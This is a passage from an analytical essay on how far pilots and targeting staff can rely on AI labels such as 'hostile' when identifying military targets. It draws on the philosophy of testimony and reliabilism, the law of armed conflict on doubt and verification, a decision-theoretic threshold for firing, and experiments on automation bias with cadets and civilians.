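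Freiman and Miller report that Ernest Sosa treats knowledge from testimony as a form of knowledge from instruments, since both give us the truth with law-like regularity. An ordinary person relies on a satellite navigation device without knowing how it works, and relies on a stranger's directions in much the same way.

Sanford Goldberg disagrees. In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012), he argues that when we accept what someone tells us, the process that forms our belief extends into the speaker's mind, so the speaker's careless reasoning can make our belief less justified. He rejects this account for clocks and other mere mechanisms. In a passage that Freiman and Miller quote, he says that reliance on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds, such as the thermometer's observed record or reasons to trust the manufacturer.

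In a case Freiman and Miller discuss, Sam takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2 degrees. The manufacturer has given an assurance that the thermometer is generally reliable, but nobody at the company has vouched for that reading. If Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she personally assures him that it is. A pilot who hears "that one's hostile" from a controller may have an assurance like Penny's, but if a classifier labels the target "hostile", the pilot has at most the manufacturer's assurance that the classifier is generally reliable.

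Freiman and Miller do not accept that this fully separates people from instruments, because some people only pass messages on. In their example, a constable asks after his wife through a chain of three people, including a paperboy, and the answer comes back the same way. The paperboy is responsible for repeating the answer accurately, but not for whether it is true. Pilots who forward a track over a data link may be in the same position. The recipient hears a trusted colleague's voice, or sees a colleague's aircraft listed as the source, although the colleague has never assessed the identification.

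In *Epistemically engineered environments*, Goldberg (2017) gives instruments a larger role. Users belong to social practices in which they are entitled to expect designers and manufacturers to meet certain standards, and perhaps to expect others to maintain the equipment. If those people fail, a user's belief may lose its justification even though the user has done nothing wrong. Goldberg discusses Bertrand Russell's example of someone who checks a stopped clock just when it happens to show the correct time, and so forms a belief that is true only by luck. Similarly, an aircraft whose threat library nobody has updated can label a target correctly by accident. The pilot's belief that the target was an enemy would then be true, but it would not be knowledge.

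### A ladder from image to recommendation

San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Comparing five kinds of information about the same distant aircraft also shows that several things change from one kind to the next.

A night-vision or infrared image is at the bottom. The eye cannot detect most infrared radiation, so the image maps the aircraft's heat rather than showing how it would look. A practised user can still see wings, engines and a tail, compare them with remembered shapes and notice if something doesn't fit. The pilot recognises the aircraft from the picture the equipment supplies. Even here, the pilot has to infer whose aircraft it is.

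A raw radar return is a blob that shows where something is but lacks the features by which people recognise aircraft. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who draws a strict line between what we can and cannot observe, counts seeing Jupiter's moons through a telescope as observation because we could travel there and look at them directly. The distant aircraft is observable by that test, since the pilot could fly closer and look, as the rules of engagement over Vietnam often required. That doesn't mean a pilot looking at the blob is observing what kind of aircraft it is.

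A fused track is the first stage at which the pilot relies on a conclusion drawn by the system, because its single symbol implies that there is one aircraft and that it is the same one as a minute ago. That conclusion can be wrong, as it was when pilots saw two symbols for one aircraft during the F-35's development. A pilot may be able to recover some of the evidence by displaying each sensor's data separately. At this stage, the track need not include any claim about the aircraft's identity.

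An AI's "hostile" label depends on a decision that the pilot may not notice, because someone has chosen how strong the evidence must be before the label appears. Freiman and Miller give the parallel of speedometers, which car manufacturers design to show more than the true speed for reasons of safety and liability. The reading therefore reflects the manufacturer's view of which mistake is worse. The threshold for a "hostile" label likewise reflects someone's view of how many friends it is acceptable to endanger to catch more enemies. A pilot who does not know the threshold cannot tell how much evidence the label represents.

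When an AI system recommends an attack, the pilot receives a proposal about what to do as well as a claim about what the object is. Wood and Rebera point out that a system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss something that bears on whether to attack, such as the fact that the soldier is bathing. A recommendation given in sentences is even harder to classify. Freiman (2023) concludes that beliefs people form by talking to conversational AI fit neither the model of testimony nor the model of instruments, which concerns signs and indicators rather than statements.

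With a raw radar return, the pilot can no longer see features that identify the target, but relies on the system to identify it only once there is a label. Between those two stages, the pilot has to identify the target from poor evidence. This leaves more to human judgment than an AI label does, and it may well produce more mistakes. A pilot's position on the ladder does not determine how likely the target is to be an enemy.

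### Whether a good track record is enough

The obvious reply to the sceptic is that a system's record matters more than anyone's ability to inspect it. This reply rests on the central idea of reliabilism, a theory Alvin Goldman developed, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow if it is still in the kitchen. A bad machine can also make one good cup, but that gives no reason to expect a second.

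Durán and Formanek adapt the theory to computers. On their version, a person who believes the result of a reliable simulation is justified without surveying its steps. They say that much of their argument extends to other uses of computers, provided that people have suitable ways of establishing reliability. They list four:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with the world, and asks whether it is accurate enough in the conditions of its intended use.
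- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether models with different structures give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques carry a record from earlier uses.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and the range of believable results. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself.

Durán and Formanek also amend Goldman's theory, which in its simplest form requires a process to be reliable but does not require the user to have any reason to think it is. They require reasons as well, specifically for trusting the methods that established the process's reliability. Under their version, if a company cites a passed test as grounds for trusting its classifier, someone must be able to explain why the test was a good one.

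One example of robustness analysis compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one tracking individuals and the other tracking populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on the timing of the epidemic, although one predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would fall ill. But the researchers had given both the same starting conditions, so agreement between the models could not reveal an error in those conditions. Likewise, agreement between two classifiers that use the same radar signal cannot reveal an error in that signal.

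A pilot who appeals to a system's record has to consider who holds it. For a new AI model, it may be mainly the manufacturer. Hardwig thinks that people who cannot judge an expert's reasoning may still refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome. A company selling a system has such a stake. An independent testing office is a better source, if it has been able to run the tests. The pilot's squadron may also have a record of its own experience, but much of it will be labels that nobody checked.

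The pilot may also not know the system's performance record. On simple reliabilism, this doesn't affect whether the pilot's belief is justified, but it matters a great deal for vouching, because someone who vouches must be ready to answer "how do you know?" A pilot who has never learned how the system performed can answer only by naming someone else who does know. On Hardwig's account that answer may be acceptable, but it again supports the system's general reliability and not this identification.

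The hardest question is whether a system's record applies to the present case. Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has succeeded in one domain may be unreliable in another. A system that was reliable in exercises over Nevada may not be reliable near an enemy who is jamming. The espresso example also assumes that the machine stays the same from day to day. If engineers retrain a classifier overnight, the pilot has a new model with no record of its own, though some confidence in the old one may carry over. Goldberg's account suggests that users are entitled to be told about changes that affect their use of an instrument.

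A track record also has to be long. Suppose investigators check 60 of a model's "hostile" labels, all from similar conditions, and find every one correct. If 5 per cent of such labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, investigators would still find all 60 correct nearly one time in twenty, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent to the same standard, they would need to verify about 300 correct labels in a row, which few wars would allow before the next software update.

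### Getting to know an opaque system

Wood and Rebera think that skilled people can use opaque systems responsibly without understanding how they work. They compare a good operator to an animal handler, who senses from small cues what the animal is doing and is likely to do next. An operator can "get to know" a system as one would a new colleague, and learn to recognise when it is near the limit of its abilities. This understanding depends on experience and character, and Wood and Rebera doubt that anyone could reduce it to rules.

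They do not think intuition justifies trusting the machine. They would deploy an opaque system only if it clearly improves matters. They describe judgment as limited and say fatigue, stress and overload can exhaust it, so commanders should hand tasks to an opaque system when they would otherwise run out of judgment for later decisions. In their view, a person who lacks a minimal understanding of how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how serious those would be should not deploy it. Someone with only a little understanding should restrict where, when and how it operates.

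This is sensible advice about when to rely on a system, but it helps a pilot less in judging a particular label. Wood and Rebera describe a guard whose system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The guard reviews the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy. The guard catches the error by checking video that is independent of the system's label, and familiarity with the system plays no part. A pilot firing beyond visual range usually has no such independent picture.

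The animal handler also gets quick and frequent feedback, since the dog's behavior soon reveals a misreading. A pilot who misreads a classifier may never find out, and retraining may change the classifier before the pilot has learned how it behaves. Wood and Rebera present an argument without experimental evidence, so they do not show that experienced operators can sense when an opaque system is wrong. Their case is strongest where people can compare the system's output with the truth many times, such as on a training range with known aircraft.

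### What a pilot can vouch for

The sceptic holds that a pilot who relies on an AI label can vouch only for the label and for his or her own checks. A military that wants the pilot to vouch for the target would therefore have to bring back visual identification or give the pilot evidence that he or she can assess. This would rule out many shots that air forces now regard as routine. The sceptic also has to explain why pilots may vouch for a height that they have read from an altimeter but not perceived.

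A strict reliabilist reaches the opposite conclusion. If the process is reliable enough in these conditions, the pilot is justified in believing that the target is an enemy and can say so. But the pilot's skill then adds nothing to the justification, so a clerk reading the same word on the same screen would be equally justified. If the system is unreliable, even the most conscientious pilot is not justified, however good the system seemed.

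A third possibility is to attribute the knowledge to the organisation rather than the pilot. *Socially Distributed Cognition and the Epistemology of Testimony* considers a similar account, which focuses on cognitive systems spread across many people and drops the usual demands on individual speakers and hearers. The pilot can then speak for the force, as one of Hardwig's physicists speaks for the team. This works well when a controller or analyst has examined the evidence about the target, but badly when everyone in the organisation is relying on the same unexamined label.

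The middle view is that a pilot can vouch for having good reason to act on the system's label, but not for the label being correct. To vouch for this much, the pilot needs to know roughly what kind of evidence produces the label, whether the system has worked in similar conditions, and whether its software and library are current. The pilot must also have looked for signs that the system was wrong. If two identifications conflict, the pilot could follow Hardwig's advice to a layperson whose experts disagree, which is to suspend belief or admit that any choice between them has no rational basis.

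A pilot who fires a missile at an object acts on the system's identification of it, but that doesn't mean the pilot vouches that the identification is correct. People often act reasonably on claims whose truth they cannot personally guarantee. A parent can defend giving a child medicine because the thermometer showed a fever, even if the reading later proves wrong. When the identification comes from an AI model that nobody can inspect, the middle view describes the pilot's position more accurately than the alternatives do.

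The manufacturer answers at most for the system's general reliability, and the pilot answers for the decision to rely on it. Nobody has vouched for the claim that a particular object is an enemy unless a controller or analyst has examined the evidence and is prepared to stand behind the identification.

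## How sure must the person who fires be?

A pilot can reasonably act on an uncertain identification if it is likely enough to be right. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how likely it must be, and many lawyers do not want a numerical threshold.

### The duty to verify and the rule of doubt

Most of the written law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States has not. Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The article also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. For a pilot who received the target from a headquarters,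 the duty to cancel may matter more than the duty to verify, since it lasts until the weapon leaves the aircraft.

Article 50 requires attackers to consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52 requires them to presume that a house, school or other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, note in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the drafters of Article 50 replaced "presumed" with "considered" partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. They also note that the presumption about objects does not cover things that are not solely civilian, such as means of transport.

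These provisions mainly concern harm to civilians on land, so they clearly cover a bomb dropped on a compound. A missile fired at another aircraft far out over the sea falls under a looser clause of Article 57, which requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The general ban on making civilians the object of attack still protects an airliner over the sea.

Most examples in the legal literature concern work done at headquarters, such as deciding whether a bridge has a military use. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify must also cover identifying the target during the attack. In Wolf's example, staff carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, but the pilots bomb from a great height for their own safety and hit a similar-looking civilian factory. If the duty ended at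 headquarters, pilots could lawfully undo the staff's work by identifying the target carelessly.

### Reasonable belief

In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted General Stanislav Galić, whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held in *Case No. IT-98-29-T* that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. To prove the crime, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person in those circumstances could not have believed the target was a combatant. This standard is more lenient toward attackers than the words "in case of doubt" suggest, because a soldier can reasonably believe that someone is a combatant and still have real doubts.

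Courts also judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried following the Second World War. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending the legality of autonomous weapons, concludes that the law holds different soldiers to different standards. An infantryman clearing a trench can often tell that a wounded enemy has stopped fighting. A pilot overhead usually can't, and the law does not require the pilot to know what only the infantryman could see. But a pilot has a weaker claim to the rule if they had time to send another query or call a controller and did neither, because the answer was reasonably available.

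States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. The legal scholar Adil Haque compares their positions in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. The Netherlands and Spain give a person the benefit of any doubt. France and the United Kingdom do so only when the doubt is substantial, and not where this would override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the amount of doubt needed to bar an attack depends on the likely harm to civilians and the military value of the target. Many military lawyers prefer a "reasonable commander" test, which bars an attack if the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold fire. This test gives a pilot little guidance unless training and the rules of engagement have already settled what reasonable pilots do.

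Haque applies these standards to an American-led coalition's airstrike on two family homes in Mosul on 21 September 2015, which killed four people. Drones had filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition took as a sign that Islamic State was controlling access. It saw no weapons, but reasoned that fighters would hide them. Haque objects that all of this fitted an ordinary household just as well. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged, so the footage should not have made the analysts any surer. The coalition nevertheless reported that the footage had provided "a level of confidence", and found the strike lawful. Haque thinks the strike failed every version of the rule, though he allows that classified evidence might change that conclusion.

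### The American position

From 2015 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that the law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Department of Defense reversed this in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Nasu and Watts complain that this goes further than the Protocol, because it applies even when nobody is in doubt.

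The revised manual is less strict than that presumption sounds. A passage quoted in another part of Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series allows decision-makers to attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target. In the same series, a lawyer who had advised American commanders objected that some doubt almost always exists, and that the manual does not say how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

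Positive identification is a separate requirement, which commanders impose through rules of engagement. American rules issued for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 defined it as "a reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. President Obama's 2013 policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty". Neither policy attached a number to the degree of confidence.

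There are good reasons not to express the required certainty as a number. A controller's tone of voice or an odd turn by an aircraft has no known error rate, and the harm from a mistake varies from target to target. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) argues against treating the required certainty as a single threshold. According to a footnote in the Pentagon's manual, the presumption of civilian status does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat.

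### A threshold from the cost of each mistake

Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, does give a number once someone has put values on the outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that the target is an enemy, *B* the benefit of striking a real enemy and *H* the harm of striking anyone else. Holding fire counts as zero, so *B* includes whatever the enemy would have done if left alone. On average, firing is worth

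*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

This is greater than zero only if

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold for firing is 90 per cent certainty that the strike is right. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent.

The formula also gives the value of another check. In the earlier example of a patrol with few enemies, a "hostile" label from one sensor gave a 50 per cent chance that the target was an enemy. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, firing on that label alone has a value of 0.5 − 4.5, or −4. If the pilot waits for a second, independent sensor with the same error rates, 5 per cent each way, and fires only if it also labels the target "hostile", the value rises to 0.475 − 0.225, or +0.25. Waiting is better than firing at once or leaving, unless the delay would let more than half of the enemies escape.

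Self-defence raises *B*, because an enemy left alone may kill the people deciding whether to shoot. For example, an unidentified aircraft is approaching a frigate, and if it is hostile and the crew holds fire, 100 sailors will die on average. If the officer counts only lives, and the only innocent possibility is an airliner with 150 people aboard, the threshold is 150/250, or 60 per cent. If the only innocent possibility is a private plane with four people aboard, the threshold falls to 4/104, or about 4 per cent, so the officer may fire even if the plane is 96 per cent likely to be civilian.

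### Objections to weighing lives this way

Haque's case against balancing centres on results like the one in the private plane case. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Haque argues against a rule that many states and lawyers had embraced, under which the required certainty rises and falls with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Haque argues that this rule would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians, because it ignores two moral differences: killing is worse than letting die, and killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them as a side effect.

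A defender of the formula can try to build these differences into *H*. If killing a person is ten times as bad as letting one die, the threshold for the private plane rises from 4 to 29 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only if killing is 25 times as bad. A larger crew on the frigate would lower it again, so no finite weight guarantees that the officer will never fire at someone who is probably a civilian.

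Haque therefore argues that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, a standard he later described as requiring a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. How much more certainty they need depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, adjusted for the difference between killing and letting die. Killing someone who poses no immediate threat normally requires conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant. Soldiers who are not sure enough must either accept whatever risk is necessary to become so or hold fire.

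In self-defence, obeying Haque's floor can lead to many more deaths than firing would. If the plane approaching the frigate is 40 per cent likely to be an attacker, 40 sailors will die on average if the crew holds fire, and 2.4 civilians if it shoots. The floor still forbids the shot. The French and British reading of the rule of doubt would probably allow it, since it makes an exception for protecting troops. People who find it monstrous to shoot down a plane that is 96 per cent likely to be civilian may find it nearly as hard to tell a crew to accept a 40 per cent chance of attack. The floor is easiest to defend when those firing are in no danger, as in the Mosul strike.

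*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, keeps a floor but defines it by the balance of the evidence rather than by the soldier's beliefs, because these raise conceptual and practical problems. It also argues that Haque counts the wrongness of killing twice if he adds it above the floor, and that this wrongness deserves little weight anyway where soldiers owe special duties to one another.

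In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the person was innocent. On this view *H* varies with the shooter's confidence, so a wrong strike at 60 per cent confidence is worse than one at 95 per cent, even though an innocent person dies in both cases.

### Evidence about this person

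Suppose intelligence establishes that 20 men are staying in a house and that 19 of them are fighters. One man walks out, too far away for anyone to recognise. The probability that he is a fighter is 95 per cent, which passes a 90 per cent threshold. Suppose instead that a drone crew filmed a man firing a mortar and has followed him since, with a 5 per cent chance that they have confused him with someone else. The probability is again 95 per cent, but many people would find striking the second man easier to justify.

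Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) offers an explanation. In Thomson's example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. The Red Cab company runs six in ten of the town's taxis, so the taxi was probably one of its own, yet it seems wrong to make the company pay for that reason alone. A witness's report of a red taxi would be different because the taxi's colour would have caused the report, whereas the company's share would be six in ten whichever taxi was there. Likewise, the mortar caused the video, but the number of fighters in the house has no such connection with whether this particular man is a fighter.

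Some philosophers argue that moral stakes affect what a person may believe as well as what he or she may do, a view they call moral encroachment. Under the formula, the stakes affect only the threshold for acting on a probability fixed by the evidence. Sarah Moss argues in *Moral Encroachment* (2018) that we often ought to keep in mind the possibility that a person is an exception to a statistical pattern. An operator who cannot rule out that the man leaving the house is the one civilian would then not be justified in believing that he is a fighter, despite the 95 per cent. If reasonable belief requires evidence of the right kind, Haque's floor may forbid the strike, even though 95 per cent easily meets the other floor, a simple preponderance of the evidence.

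One reply is that all identification is probabilistic, including identification by sight. Pilots sometimes misidentify aircraft by eye, and Wolf makes the same point about uniforms. The law permits attacks on soldiers because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is only a proxy for that membership. It works well when armies make their soldiers wear uniforms and can keep others from wearing them.

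This reply does not defeat Thomson's distinction, because she does not claim that individualised evidence is certain. A soldier wears the uniform because he is a soldier, however often the inference from uniform to soldier fails. Accuracy is a more serious problem for her view. If a statistical profile is right 95 times in 100 and a brief glimpse is right 85 times, a rule that accepts only the glimpse will triple the number of wrong strikes. Civilians have an interest in the method that makes fewer mistakes. But a profile concentrates its mistakes on particular groups, such as fighters' neighbours and relatives, who cannot reduce the danger by behaving peacefully.

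Both kinds of evidence about an aircraft may appear on the display as the same symbol. A radar return from spinning engine blades is individualised, since this aircraft's engine produced it. A "hostile" label based only on the aircraft's presence in a forbidden zone is much less specific to this aircraft. If both are right equally often, the formula gives them equal weight, and a pilot who wants to weigh them differently needs to know which kind of evidence produced the label.

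### Using a machine's confidence score

A confidence score can serve as the *p* in the formula only if it is calibrated for the conditions and mix of targets the pilot faces, and only if it measures the probability that the source is a lawful target. A score of 93 per cent for "this signal comes from an SA-20 radar" does not measure that probability. It also leaves out any information that the pilot has and the software lacks, such as a warning that an ally operates the same radar.

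Some scores may not be probabilities. According to a disputed press account, which Wolf discusses but does not assume is accurate, an Israeli system called Lavender rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Wolf reads the rating as a probability, but also suggests that it may have reflected how many of the militants' typical features a person shared. That number may not match the probability. In Wolf's invented figures, a person with all ten features has a 90 per cent chance of being a target, and a person with nine has an 80 or 75 per cent chance, depending on which is missing. A single contrary feature, such as being female, can cut the chance to 0.1 per cent.

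A similar confusion about error rates affects Wolf's own argument. Wolf uses "rate of false positives" to mean both the share of civilians whom a system wrongly selects and the share of its selections who are civilians. The formula depends on the second share, which was half on the patrol described earlier, not 5 per cent.

Legally, even a well-calibrated score is only one piece of evidence. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict) argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment. A commander who knows only that the screen shows 93 has not made that evaluation, but may reasonably rely on specialists who have.

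Software can also turn an open legal standard into a fixed one. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI does this to targeting rules with relatively indeterminate terms. If engineers set a system to propose only targets that score above 90, they have in effect decided that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good. That threshold may be defensible for a lone vehicle in a desert, but it is far too low for an object that might be an airliner and poses no immediate danger.

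### Whether "feasible" verification includes AI

The more tools a force has, the more the duty to do everything feasible requires of it. Wolf quotes a statement from the ICTY that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. An ICRC document records the argument that decision-support systems can help forces comply with the law because they analyse more information more quickly. If an aircraft carries an AI identification system that has been shown to catch errors, and consulting it takes a second, ignoring it would seem to breach the duty. Wolf adds that AI is not inherently more prone to false positives than people are. But if the older method makes fewer mistakes, the duty may require the force to use it instead, depending on the military disadvantage of doing so.

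Checking the AI's proposals can also be a feasible precaution. Wolf regards a measure as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or real targets missed. The duty to check is therefore stronger for less accurate systems. If 20% of a system's proposals are wrong, a check that halves the errors prevents 100 wrong selections per thousand proposals. If 1% are wrong, the same check prevents five, and it may no longer be required if it is slow.

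A human check helps most when it uses evidence that the software did not. Wolf contrasts this with a "plausibility test", in which a person looks at some of the same data and judges whether the proposal seems right. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but also rejects 5 per cent of the correct proposals. On average, the reviewer approves 90.5 proposals, of which 85.5 are correct, so the chance that an approved target is genuine rises from 90 to about 94 per cent. If the reviewer catches one error in ten, that chance hardly changes. The reported check on Lavender's proposals was whether the person was male, which could not reveal that a man was a civilian.

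Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that such systems merely aid human decision-makers. They argue that the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting, the systems' errors and people's cognitive biases can together lead to breaches of the duty to take precautions. It would be odd if a force could choose to generate targets faster than its staff can examine them and then plead that careful verification was not feasible. According to JUSTICE, the Israeli military maintains that its AI systems belong to an early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that later stages include corroboration and legal review of each target.

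Staffing also limits what a force can verify. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East, asked in early 2025 to keep all 16 of its civilian-harm specialists. The command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian protection programme to a handful of people across the military, though officials have since considered reviving part of it.

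## Do people correct the machine's advice or defer to it?

A person who reviews a machine's proposals can prevent a wrong strike only if they notice that a proposal is wrong. Experiments have found that people sometimes follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) and sometimes reject it even when the machine is more accurate than they are (algorithm aversion).

### Omission, commission and the early experiments

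The study of automation bias began in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the usual definition, which Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave in 1998. Under this definition, people show automation bias when they use a machine's signals as a substitute for looking for information themselves. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when an air-defence officer overlooks a missile because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer fires at an airliner because the display labels it "hostile".

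Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task in 1999. People without a computer aid monitored the system better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid sometimes missed events it didn't flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments contradicted it.

Automation can also weaken the checks crew members make on one another. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less among themselves before acting.

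*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a finding by Mosier and colleagues that experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission.

These studies used specialists and fairly simple automation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task with advice from an AI or a human. They found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to rely on it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, which is known as automation bias, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Very few participants knew much about AI, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about it correctly.

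### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to future officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the task in May 2025. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

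Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of either 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. They also read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. They could then keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

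The study measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. It reports two different measures of how often people followed wrong advice.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
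| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The predicted rates are about twice the shares above them because the advice was wrong in only about half the trials. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and are the better guide to what happens when a machine errs. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did.

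Even the predicted rates probably understate how persuasive the AI was, because the analysis seems to include participants whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore could not switch to the wrong answer. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. If they did equally well in the later rounds, wrong advice changed about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers (8.3 divided by 0.77) and about 35 per cent of the civilians'.

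The figures for rejecting correct advice need even more care. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But they count every participant who did not switch as rejecting correct advice, and someone who already agrees with the advice has no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 trials in total. The analysis has 516, so it apparently includes the rounds in which cadets and the AI agreed from the start.

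If about 258 of those trials had correct advice and cadets began with the right answer 77 per cent of the time, only about 59 of their first answers conflicted with the advice. The researchers counted 229 rejections, so on these assumptions, in at least 170 of them the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore offers good evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but little evidence about how often either group refused good advice.

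Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the message said the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas civilians switched about equally often either way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers, and they were much less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

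The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the model neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in ways the model could not fully adjust for. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also received a small amount of course credit for taking part.

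No participant had nearly as much at stake as a real pilot or air-defence officer, and the cadets were all students. Participants also judged the aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas a person approving targets from an AI decision-support system usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent opinion. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice.

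### When the evidence has gone from the screen

Making their own judgment first did not stop people from deferring to a robot in two simulated drone-strike experiments. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and the other with 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard or read the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

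The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. After disagreement, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Because their initial answers were usually correct and the robot's objections were random, participants who deferred often gave up correct answers. They reversed the decision to kill about as often as they reversed the identification.

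Participants in this drone-strike task could not look at the symbol again, so they had only a doubtful memory to weigh against the advice of a robot that most of them thought intelligent. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft's features with a guide in the rounds that measured automation bias. An operator who has only a fused track and a label is closer to the position of the drone-strike participants, though a trained operator might know more about the system's failures. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military identification and that they did not test soldiers.

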